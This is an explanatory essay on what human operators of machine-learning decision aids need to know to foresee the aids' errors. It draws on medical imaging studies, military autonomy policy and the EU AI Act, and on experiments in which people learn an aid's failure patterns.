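# What operators must understand to anticipate failures of machine-learning decision aids

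## What it means to anticipate a decision aid's failure

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or an action to an operator, who decides whether to follow the recommendation. The operator is the person who uses the aid, as distinct from the people who build or repair it. Doctors use such aids to diagnose patients, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, banks to approve loans, and armed forces to identify targets. All these aids are sometimes wrong, and an operator who can't tell when they are wrong contributes little beyond formal approval.

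Operators may need to understand how a decision aid works inside to anticipate its failures, or they may only need to know the conditions under which it fails, much as a driver can know that an old car won't start in the cold without knowing anything about batteries. These two views lead to different training courses and manuals, but they are harder to distinguish than they seem.

The failures of machine-learning aids are hard to anticipate partly because these aids learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that designers wrote down. With a rule-based aid, such as an alarm that sounds when a patient's blood oxygen falls below a set level, someone who wants to know where it will go wrong can at least start from the threshold. A learned system often has no such starting point, and even its builders find many of its failures by running it and looking at what it got wrong.

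### A doctor advised by a classifier

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the situation with a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special but costly outpatient programme. A classifier (a learned system that sorts cases into categories) predicts whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days and uses that prediction to recommend for or against the programme. The doctor then accepts or overrides the recommendation.

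A failure pattern is a recognisable kind of case in which a system errs more often than usual. Suppose the classifier errs more often with older patients who have high blood pressure and with younger patients who have low blood pressure. A doctor who has learnt this pattern can set the advice aside when a young patient with low blood pressure comes in, even without knowing what the classifier computes.

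Real failure patterns are seldom easy to spot. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a machine-learning system built to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall area under the ROC curve was 0.87, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every sick patient above every healthy one scores 1. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The system scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Four-fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain, so these easier cases dominated the average. They also mattered least, because a treated collapsed lung is usually benign, while an untreated one can kill.

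Much newer systems have the same weakness. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, which developers train on large, varied collections of data and then adapt to particular tasks. When the researchers trained only a final layer on top of one model, it found 96.7% of small collapsed lungs with a chest tube in view. On cases without a tube, all eight models did no better than guessing. Retraining the whole of the model that had scored 96.7% raised its result on cases without a tube to 72%, which is still too low to rely on.

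A radiologist could immediately act on the failure pattern "look again when there is no drain." The likely explanation, that the systems had learned to use the drain as a proxy for the disease, is a fact about how they work. In this case, somebody found the pattern first by reviewing errors, and the explanation came later. Knowing the explanation would also lead a radiologist to expect false alarms in patients whose lung has recovered while the drain is still in, which a list of missed cases would not show.

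### What an operator might know

A mental model is a person's picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed how different fields used the term and chose to define mental models by their purpose, which is to let people describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing now, and predict what it will do next. They conceded that this definition is uncomfortably close to "knowledge" in general and that the concept might be of marginal value. Specifying which knowledge is meant avoids this problem.

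The literature usually divides an operator's understanding of a system into two kinds. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish a functional mental model, knowing how to use something, from a structural one, knowing in detail how and why it works. Their example of a simple model is a novice's belief that a computer shows whatever one types and remembers it once one presses "save". The novice has never heard of memory or disks, but can correctly predict that switching off without saving will lose the work. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) based an experiment with an AI writing assistant on the same distinction in *From Use to Oversight*. They also point out that mental models are partial, keep changing and are sometimes wrong.

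Knowledge of failure patterns fits badly into this split. The novice's picture does include a failure, but only one, and only because losing unsaved work is part of learning what the button is for. Nothing in the operating instructions for an X-ray classifier need mention drains. Nor does a description of the inner workings automatically supply the pattern. Bansal and colleagues separate the question "How does the system work?" from the question "When does the system err?", and they warn that an explanation may answer the first without making the second any clearer. (An explanation, in this literature, is information shown to the operator about why the system gave a particular output.)

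Research on experienced operators has led to a similar view. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a project by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues on control-room operators at petrochemical plants. The team first defined a mental model as someone's understanding of how a thing works. After a field study with eight operators, they widened the definition to include how the system fails, how to work around those failures, and how the system can confuse people. Eight people is a small sample, and a chemical plant isn't a learned system, but the study suggests that experienced operators' mental models cover more than how a system works.

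Operators also need to know the system's state, meaning what it is set to do at this moment, including its mode, its inputs and which of its parts are working. Rouse and Morris list what a system is doing separately from how it operates. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on people working alongside AI, makes much the same distinction between a fairly stable mental model and a "situation model", which the operator has to keep up to date and which includes the automation's states and modes. A doctor might know the readmission classifier and its failure patterns thoroughly but be unaware that this morning's blood results never loaded.

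### The error boundary

Bansal and colleagues give the idea of "when the system errs" a formal shape. Call a case $x$ and the system's output on it $h(x)$. The error boundary is a function

$$f : (x, h(x)) \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

which is true where the output is correct and false where it isn't. It divides all possible cases into those the system gets right and those it gets wrong. This is a different thing from the system's decision boundary, which divides cases by the answer given, in this example "will return to hospital" from "will not".

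The operator has a model of that function, $m : x' \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$, which marks the cases where the operator trusts the system. Here $x'$ is the set of features the operator can see, which may differ from the features the system uses. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record leaves out, while the classifier may have the latest test results and trends, which the doctor hasn't looked at. Two patients who look alike to the doctor can then be quite different inputs to the classifier, and errors that follow a strict rule based on the classifier's inputs will look random to the doctor.

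Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary stochastic when the available features don't fully separate a system's errors from its successes. This can happen because the features are mismatched, because the system uses a simpler fit that gets some borderline cases wrong, or because no available data fully predict the outcome. An operator can then know, at best, how often the system fails on a type of case, for example that the classifier is wrong about a third of the time with a certain sort of patient.

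When $m$ and $f$ disagree, the operator either accepts a wrong output (overreliance, where $m$ is true and $f$ is false) or rejects a correct one (underreliance, where $m$ is false and $f$ is true). A doctor who sees the classifier fail with a few older patients with high blood pressure, and concludes that it is unreliable for all older patients, will override many correct recommendations. A doctor who has noticed the failures only among men will keep accepting wrong answers about women.

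As written, $m$ depends only on the case, so the operator can apply it before any output appears. This is failure prediction, which means judging in advance that the system is likely to be wrong on a case. Error detection means recognising that an output already given is wrong, so the operator's model must also include $h(x)$ and perhaps the confidence the system reports. The two tasks require different abilities. A radiologist who can see the collapsed lung in the image will detect the miss without knowing anything about the classifier. A clerk who can't read an X-ray, but knows about the drains and can recognise one, could still pick out the risky films for a second reading.

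### What knowing the errors is worth

A small example with money shows what is at stake. The payoffs come from an online game that Bansal and colleagues used to study how people learn an aid's errors. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and overriding the aid earns nothing either way. If the aid is right with probability $p$, accepting its answer is worth on average

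$$4p - 16(1 - p) = 20p - 16$$

cents, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. An operator should therefore accept only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

Now assume an aid that is right in exactly 80 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts everything earns 320 cents on the right answers and loses 320 on the wrong ones, for an average of zero. Overriding everything also earns zero, so the aid is worthless to someone who knows only its accuracy. An operator who can identify 10 of the 20 errors in advance, and overrides those, still earns the 320 but loses only 160, which comes to 1.6 cents a decision. One who knows all 20 earns 3.2 cents. The aid is the same in each case. The same sum for a somewhat worse and a somewhat better aid gives these averages, in cents per decision:

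| Aid is right in | Accept everything | Know half the errors | Know all the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of cases | −2.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 80% of cases | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 90% of cases | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

An operator who knows half the errors of the 80% aid earns nearly as much as one who accepts every answer from the 90% aid. The knowledge doesn't have to be precise. Accepting a wrong answer costs 16 cents, while overriding a right one forgoes only 4, so it pays to override a whole class of cases if more than one in five of the aid's answers there are wrong. Suppose an operator's rule of thumb catches all 20 errors of the 80% aid but also overrides 20 right answers. That operator accepts 60 right answers and no wrong ones, earning 2.4 cents a decision, which is more than an operator who knows exactly which answers are wrong in 10 of the 20 cases. Such a crude rule would do much worse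 if a needless override cost as much as a missed error.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) reaches a similar result in a more general setting. The paper models a generative AI system whose reliability varies sharply between tasks that look similar. A "blind" user, who sees only overall quality, must use the tool for every task or not at all. A user who can see how reliable it is on the current task benefits from it even when a blind user would be right to refuse it. This knowledge is worth less once the tool is good enough to use blind. Similarly, in the table, knowing all the errors adds 3.2 cents with the 80% aid but only 1.6 cents with the 90% aid, compared with the better of accepting everything and overriding everything.

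Gans also gives a reason to distrust the overall figure. Suppose a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, and the long spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If a system's gaps in competence are like these spans, a test that counts every gap once will make the system look safer than its users find it. This model is stylised and doesn't measure an actual system, but the X-ray case shows that an overall score can mislead in practice, since the average there hid the patients most at risk.

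### Knowing about a failure and acting on it

Operators don't reliably override the errors they know about, contrary to the assumption in the sums above. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

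*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and the review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That conclusion is based on studies of the automation of the time, and teaching operators about failures may still help. But the findings do mean that a correct answer on a written test is not evidence that the operator will catch the failure on a busy shift.

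Human-factors researchers call what the operator needs at such a moment situation awareness. The standard definition, which the National Academies take from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Predicting an aid's failure means applying the third level to the aid itself. For example, the doctor might perceive that the blood-pressure field on the screen is blank, comprehend that the classifier is therefore working without one of its inputs, and project that its advice on the rest of the morning's patients will be unreliable.

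For an AI system, the National Academies say this awareness includes understanding what the system can and can't do, whether it can handle the current situation, and how it might err. They identify uncertainty at each level: data may be missing, late or contradictory; the algorithms that combine and classify the data may misinterpret them; and forecasts based on the result may be wrong. An operator can often detect the first kind of problem by checking the system's state. Knowing how the system works is most plausibly necessary for the second kind, since a doctor who sees that a blood pressure reading is missing still has to know whether the classifier ignores the missing value, fills in an average, or treats it as zero. Even then, an instruction in the manual not to rely on the advice when blood pressure is missing might work just as well.

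## Rules and arguments about what operators must understand

Several official rules set out what people must know before they operate an automated weapon or act on the advice of a high-risk AI system. Most require them to know what the system can and can't do. Some also call for explanations, but often don't make clear who must explain the system or to whom.

### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive therefore applies to some decision aids, because a weapon that finds and ranks possible targets but leaves the choice to the operator is semi-autonomous.

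Under the directive, the armed services must review their training to make sure that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with the system. "Capabilities" and "limitations" clearly refer to what the system does and where it stops working. The directive doesn't define "functioning", which could mean how the system works internally or little more than what happens when someone turns it on. The rules on system state are more specific. The interface must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and give "transparent feedback on system status".

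A separate clause requires that the technology and data behind a weapon be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, pointed out that this requirement was new and connected it with deep learning, whose rapid rise began in 2012, the year of the original directive. The original, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required an interface "readily understandable to trained operators" but did not include transparency, auditability or explainability in its list of design requirements.

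The new clause uses the phrase "explainable *by*" relevant personnel, so those personnel must be able to give an explanation, but operators are not entitled to receive one. The 2023 directive defines "operator" in its glossary and uses that word for the person running the weapon, but it never defines "relevant personnel". A test engineer who could explain how a target-recognition network reaches its answers would seem to satisfy the clause, even if no operator could explain it.

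These rules are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed the continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The memorandum requires national-security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but doesn't mention explainability. It also orders a training curriculum on the current state of AI, "including its capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". If the new directive follows that wording, American policy will put even more emphasis on knowing the limits of AI systems.

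Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a hurried update might cut back testing and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the "targeting recommendations" of AI decision aids. The 2023 directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so software that sends suggested targets to a headquarters, but isn't part of any weapon, could fall outside the directive and its training requirements.

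Congress may also write some of these requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a draft approved in summer 2026 would require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The monitoring data would help an operator follow the system's state, while the records would mostly be useful for reconstructing an attack afterwards.

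The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, came closer to demanding an explanation in its 2021 position, which recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This wording concerns the weapon's effects, so a commander might meet the standard by knowing what a missile will hit, with little idea of how its computer works. But explaining an effect usually means saying something about its cause, and that seems hard to do for a surprising attack without some knowledge of how the weapon works.

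Other governments mostly use broader phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", British military policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban. The quoted phrases describe how much influence a person should have over a weapon, but not what the person must know to have it.

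The EU AI Act, which exempts purely military systems, is more explicit. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, so that the people overseeing them can understand their "relevant capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that affect the system's accuracy, which comes close to a duty to disclose failure patterns. Neither article requires overseers to know how the system works inside. Article 86 creates a right to an explanation, but only for people affected by a decision, such as rejected borrowers.

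In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A congressional watchdog also found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's existing guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The Pentagon holds "the human operator and the chain of command" responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool, according to a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If operators are to be blamed for a system's mistakes, it matters a good deal what they could have known about those mistakes.

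### Wood's argument against relying on explanations

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are useful to the people who design and repair AI systems but much less useful to the people who use them in battle. Explainable AI is research that tries to make a system's behaviour intelligible by providing explanations. It responds to the opacity of many learned systems, where people can't follow how an input leads to an output. Some systems are opaque in practice because they have too many interconnected parts for anyone to trace, while others may be opaque in principle because their designers can't fully track what they have learned.

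Wood starts with weapons that contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles look for the radio signals of radar stations and jammers. Close-in weapon systems, which defend against incoming missiles, identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, and Wood thinks soldiers can use such a weapon responsibly if they know "when it will function correctly and when it won't". Knowing why might help them learn the dos and don'ts faster, but they don't need to become engineers to recognise a situation that is likely to cause an accident.

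These weapons are a poor test of the claim because their rules are simple enough for operators to predict likely mistakes from them. Anyone who knows that a ship's gun judges threats by speed and heading can work out that it might fire on a friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship. The operators learn something about how the weapons work with almost no effort, so their success can't show that they could do without that knowledge.

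Wood argues that opacity is also harmless in some learned systems. AI pilots have beaten human pilots at several aspects of simulated dogfighting, and their choice of manoeuvres is probably opaque. But Wood expects few targeting mistakes when one fighter jet is already in close combat with another. The argument is harder to make for systems that have to tell a soldier from a farmer. Nobody can train such a system on every scene, from every angle and in every sort of weather, so it will sometimes do something new.

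Wood draws on Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, on predictability and understandability in military AI. Michel imagines a drone mapping a network of tunnels. The drone can be technically predictable, meaning that it performs as reliably as it did in tests, but operationally unpredictable, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels and so nobody can say which way it will turn. Understandability is a separate property, which Michel defines as how well a particular person can grasp why the system does what it does. The soldiers who launched the drone might not understand its behavior even if it maps every tunnel perfectly.

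Wood replies that operational unpredictability is not unique to machines, since nobody could list in advance everything a human scout would do in those tunnels either. For Wood, the important question is whether people can predict what the system will do *given* a particular input. This standard is sensible and fits the idea of an error boundary, because operators don't have to know which case $x$ will turn up next, provided they can tell whether the system would get it right.

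Wood then accepts, for the sake of argument, that opacity undermines even this conditional kind of prediction, and considers whether explanations would restore it. Explanations can't help during a mission that nobody is watching. Reading them before launch would help little, since the weapon's choices may depend on factors such as the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A complete list of these factors would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out combinations that matter.

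Explanations may do harm even when a person oversees the system. Wood cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of an image classifier that produced two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One map marked the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and the other marked the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two maps looked almost the same. An operator who treats such maps as justifications could easily approve a bad target. Experiments on recognising wrong answers have examined this danger. A fuller explanation might expose the error, but it would take longer to read and might require a soldier who is also trained as a computer scientist.

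There is also an organisational risk that commanders will assume anyone trained on one explainable system can operate another, or that a thoughtful beginner can manage if the explanations are good. Wood fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and deploy systems without anyone who knows them well enough to doubt them.

Most of these points concern explanations of particular outputs. They are much weaker objections to general knowledge of how a system works, which an operator can learn in a classroom months earlier and doesn't have to read in combat. This knowledge should be most useful when a commander is about to launch a weapon that nobody will supervise, because the commander has to predict its failures beforehand. Wood relies largely on a comparison with dogs to argue that operators can do without general knowledge as well.

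### The dog handler

Wood proposes treating opaque AI systems the way armies treat assault dogs, with dedicated handlers who train alongside a particular system from early on. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, but the dogs train extensively and work with a handler who knows them well. They are generally predictable but sometimes do something unwanted, and the handler's job is to recognise when that is likely.

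Wood's best illustration is his dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means that Buddy thinks there might be food nearby. Another means that he knows there is and hopes to get to it first, so Wood has to leash him at once. Wood could tell a stranger that the second kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might better understand why dogs behave as they do and still predict Buddy's behavior less well than Wood can. Wood also attributes the USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner to poor teamwork between people and machines, not to opacity.

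The example of Buddy is persuasive about how much people can learn without a theory, but it doesn't show what theory adds, because the psychologist has never met the dog. It shows that someone who knows a dog well can do better than an expert who doesn't, which few people would dispute. A test of what theory adds would compare two handlers who had spent equally long with the same dog, only one of whom had also studied animal behaviour.

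The analogy has other weaknesses, and software updates are probably the most serious. A dog changes little from one day to the next, but an update may change how a learned system behaves, and its handler may see no outward sign of the change. The Department of Defense requires testing after changes, but a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The same directive requires tests to confirm that a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Rapid reprogramming helps an army correct errors and respond to enemy tricks, but each correction may make some of the handler's experience obsolete.

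Frequent changes of supplier would make this worse. The White House memorandum orders procurement rules that allow "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should prevent secret updates, but an approved update could still change which vehicles a sergeant's system confuses with tanks. A good handler would need at least a warning that the model has changed, and preferably some practice with the new version before relying on it.

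Unlike dogs, autonomous systems can also come in thousands of identical copies. Wood recommends dedicated handlers for individual systems or small groups of them, but also mentions American plans to use thousands of new autonomous systems. Finding that many handlers would be difficult. However, two copies of the same model with the same settings share their quirks, unlike two dogs of the same breed. Every copy therefore has the same undiscovered failures, but once a failure is found in one, the operators of all the others can be warned. A shared list of failure patterns might partly replace a personal handler.

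A neural network's behavior in unfamiliar surroundings is harder to predict than a dog's. Someone who takes a dog to a strange city can guess many of its reactions because people and dogs both get tired, hungry and frightened, and the dog tends to show that it is nervous before it bites. People have no comparable instinct for a neural network, which may report high confidence in a place unlike anything in its training data. A dog's handler also usually sees the result within seconds, while someone who approves a strike on a building may never find out whether the system was right about who was inside. Without that feedback, years of use may teach an operator very little.

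### Predicting failures that nobody has seen

Experience is least helpful with conditions that haven't come up yet. Suppose a system has made no mistakes in $n$ independent cases. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is given by

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 desert missions without an error, an operator can be fairly sure that the system fails in fewer than about 1% of such missions. That estimate doesn't cover forest missions. To predict how the system will perform in forests, the operator needs some reason to think that it will or won't work the same way there, and knowing how the system works could provide one.

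Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that everyone involved in using AI for decisions with grave consequences needs a basic understanding of how machine learning works. Their account is simple enough to teach in a short course. A learned system is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. For a classifier, the result approximates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each answer $y$ given the input $x$. In most deployed systems the parameters then stay fixed, so the system does not learn during use.

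They illustrate the consequences by fitting a curve to 11 slightly inaccurate points taken from the parabola $y = x^2$. The fitted curve stays near the parabola where the points are close together, but strays from it in a wide gap between two points, where there are no data to constrain it. It still gives a value for every $x$ in the gap, with no sign that the value is a guess. Someone who understands this has a reason to be suspicious of unusual cases before any of them has gone wrong. An operator who learns only from past cases is in much the same position as the curve, because they also have to fill in the gaps between those cases.

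Two hypothetical examples from Stadelmann and colleagues show what an operator might foresee. In one, a system ranks possible targets by comparing them with patterns from earlier conflicts. It ranks highly a site that looks like a place of hostile activity, but civilians started using such sites for their own supplies after the developers collected the training data. In the other, a system looks for sharp departures from normal behaviour and misses a gradual change over several weeks. An analyst who knows that the first system has learned only from earlier conflicts, and that the second responds only to sharp changes, could anticipate both failures.

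A manual could cover both as well. It might tell analysts to recheck any site whose use may have changed since a certain date, and to look for slow trends themselves. But analysts who understand the mechanism could come up with these warnings even when the manual's writers hadn't thought of them. This matters in war, where enemies look for failures that nobody has listed. The Department of Defense includes decoys, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure.

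Knowing how people will combine a system's outputs can matter too. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right about 95% of individual images. Checking one large item may take 30 images, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.785.$$

An operator who has heard only that the system is "95% accurate" will be surprised. The independence assumption is doubtful, since a dirty lens could spoil all 30 images of one item and leave other items untouched, but the basic point still holds. Here again, a manufacturer could print the error rate for whole items.

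Stadelmann and colleagues claim that a basic understanding of machine learning "ensures" realistic expectations, rather than just helping operators learn them faster. They offer no experiment to support this, and parts of their own account count against it. They acknowledge that even developers have to test a model to find out how accurate it is. If developers can't work out a system's weak spots from its design, an operator who has taken a short course certainly can't. General knowledge of machine learning suggests the kinds of case that deserve suspicion, but it wouldn't have led a radiologist to look for chest drains.

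Their practical proposals also resemble Wood's. Stadelmann and colleagues want soldiers and AI systems to train together in "co-learning labs". In their fictional example, a sergeant rehearses rescue missions until she knows when the system is reliable and which signs suggest that it has missed something. Engineers then use recordings of the exercises to adjust the system to her team. Wood and Stadelmann's group therefore agree that operators need long practice with the particular system they will use, but disagree about whether a lesson on machine learning should come first. A sensible army would probably provide the lesson anyway, because it costs little compared with the practice, and then check whether it helped.

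### The parallel with medicine

Doctors have long relied on treatments that they can't explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that they also used lithium to treat mood disorders without knowing how it worked. Medical theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is so patchy, carefully testing whether something works can matter more than explaining how. He argues that regulators should make sure a medical AI system has proved accurate for a well-defined purpose, and that doctors should use it only for that purpose.

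London's argument quite strongly supports the need to know a system's limits. A doctor can safely prescribe a poorly understood drug because other people have tested it and recorded the correct dose, the side effects and the patients who shouldn't take it. But building those records takes years of trials and reporting, during which the drug stays the same. A targeting system may go through several versions in that time, and armies can't run controlled trials of future wars. The argument applies best to stable systems that do the same job many times and whose results somebody checks.

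*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a study in which researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, and the model had learned their lower death rate without the reason for it. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients, partly because it might have learned similar patterns that they couldn't see.

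Researchers deciding whether to release the system found a dangerous failure by reading the model's rules, before any patient was harmed, so the case counts in favour of understanding how a system works. But a doctor on the ward would have needed only the rule "ignore the low-risk score if the patient has asthma". This resembles Wood's division of labour, in which designers and troubleshooters need explanations and users need to know when to distrust the output.

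In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard raise another objection to London. They argue that patients benefit from a system only through what doctors do with its output, so a less accurate system that doctors can interpret may do patients more good than an accurate black box that they misread or refuse to use. This argument depends on how doctors behave with both kinds of system, which philosophy can't establish.

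### The mental model matrix

Joseph Borders, Gary Klein and Ron Besuijen's mental model matrix, which grew out of the study of petrochemical operators, doesn't make anyone choose between these kinds of knowledge. It has one row for the system and one for its user, with a column each for capabilities and limitations. For the classifier that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, it might look like this:

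| | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| System | How it works: it compares the patient's record with those of past patients | How it fails: it errs more often with young patients who have low blood pressure |
| User | How to make it work: check that this morning's blood results have loaded | How people get confused: a doctor takes "unlikely to return" to mean "well" |

The matrix makes it easier to see what a training course or rule leaves out. American training requirements for autonomous weapons deal mostly with the top row. The EU AI Act also covers part of the bottom right-hand cell, because it includes a requirement about people's tendency to over-rely on a system. Wood's dog handlers know a great deal about failures and how to work around them, but have almost none of the knowledge in the top left-hand cell. Stadelmann and colleagues want operators to have that knowledge, and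 also to learn how stress, time pressure and bias affect their own judgment.

Experienced operators usually know something about all four, so it is hard to tell from their performance which kind of knowledge they are using. A control-room veteran who predicts that a pump will fail may be reasoning from how the pump works or remembering the last time it failed. An experiment can separate the two by teaching some people only how a system works and others only where it fails, then testing both groups on unfamiliar cases.

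## Experiments on learning a system's failures from experience

Operators can learn something about when an aid fails without being taught, by watching it succeed and fail. Wood's dog handlers learn this way, and so do most people who use a chatbot. Experiments suggest that people learn fairly well when the failures follow a simple rule and they find out immediately whether the aid was right. They do much worse when some of the errors are random, and they tend to expect a machine to fail on the same things that people find difficult.

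### The assembly line

Bansal and colleagues used an online game in which the player works on an assembly line, labelling objects of various shapes, colours and sizes as defective or not. A simulated aid called Marvin recommends a label for each object. The player can accept the recommendation, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always finds the correct label but earns nothing. After every round the game shows the result and the money won or lost.

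The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defective object. Participants could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In the basic version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a certain rule, such as being both red and square, and right about all the others. For each condition the researchers hired 25 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

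On average, the workers learned. Over the rounds, their earnings moved closer to what a player who knew Marvin's rule would have earned. One worker's log shows how uneven the learning can be. Marvin was failing on all small circles, whatever their colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker soon began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones, losing 16 cents each time. Eventually the worker started overriding those too, but then accepted a wrong answer on a small red circle, as if the new suspicion had replaced the old one. The worker then concluded that Marvin failed on small circles regardless of colour. This worker made most of their mistakes before round 45 and played almost perfectly afterwards.

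Under the game's payoffs, a rule that is too narrow, such as "small red circles", usually loses the operator more than one that is too broad, such as "all small objects". Operators can also easily settle on a rule that is too narrow, because the first few failures they see will usually share some irrelevant feature.

### What makes a failure pattern learnable

Bansal and colleagues then made the rule harder. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. This may be because there were more possible rules to consider. If every feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 rules of the "red and square" type and six allow 60, and a patient's record has far more than six features. If Marvin's failures follow two such rules at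 once, even three features give 66 possible pairs.

The effect of making a single rule more specific is less clear. When the number of features was fixed, workers earned more if the rule had more conditions ("small red square" instead of "red square"). Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. But in a companion study, they report that people find rules with fewer conditions easier to learn.

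Randomness in Marvin's failures hurt workers' choices the most. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and was always right about the rest. With these one-sided errors, workers improved until nearly all of them were choosing correctly, though more slowly as the randomness increased. The 70% version also had more rounds in which fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin even though it was right. In another version the errors were two-sided, with Marvin failing on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. The share of workers making the best choice in that version stayed close to 50% and hardly rose with practice.

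One-sided errors are easier to learn from because every error is an example of the pattern. A worker who has seen Marvin fail on a small red circle and a small blue one can rule out colour. With two-sided errors, a given failure may have nothing to do with the pattern. If a quarter of the objects fit the pattern, errors on those objects occur in $0.25 \times 0.85 \approx 0.21$ of all rounds and errors on other objects in $0.75 \times 0.15 \approx 0.11$, so about one error in three falls outside the pattern.

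Workers in the two-sided condition also had less incentive to learn the pattern. Outside the rule Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its answer was worth $20 \times 0.85 - 16 = 1$ cent on average, compared with 4 cents when the errors were one-sided. A worker who pressed "compute" every time lost very little. Some workers who seemed unable to learn the pattern may have sensibly decided not to try.

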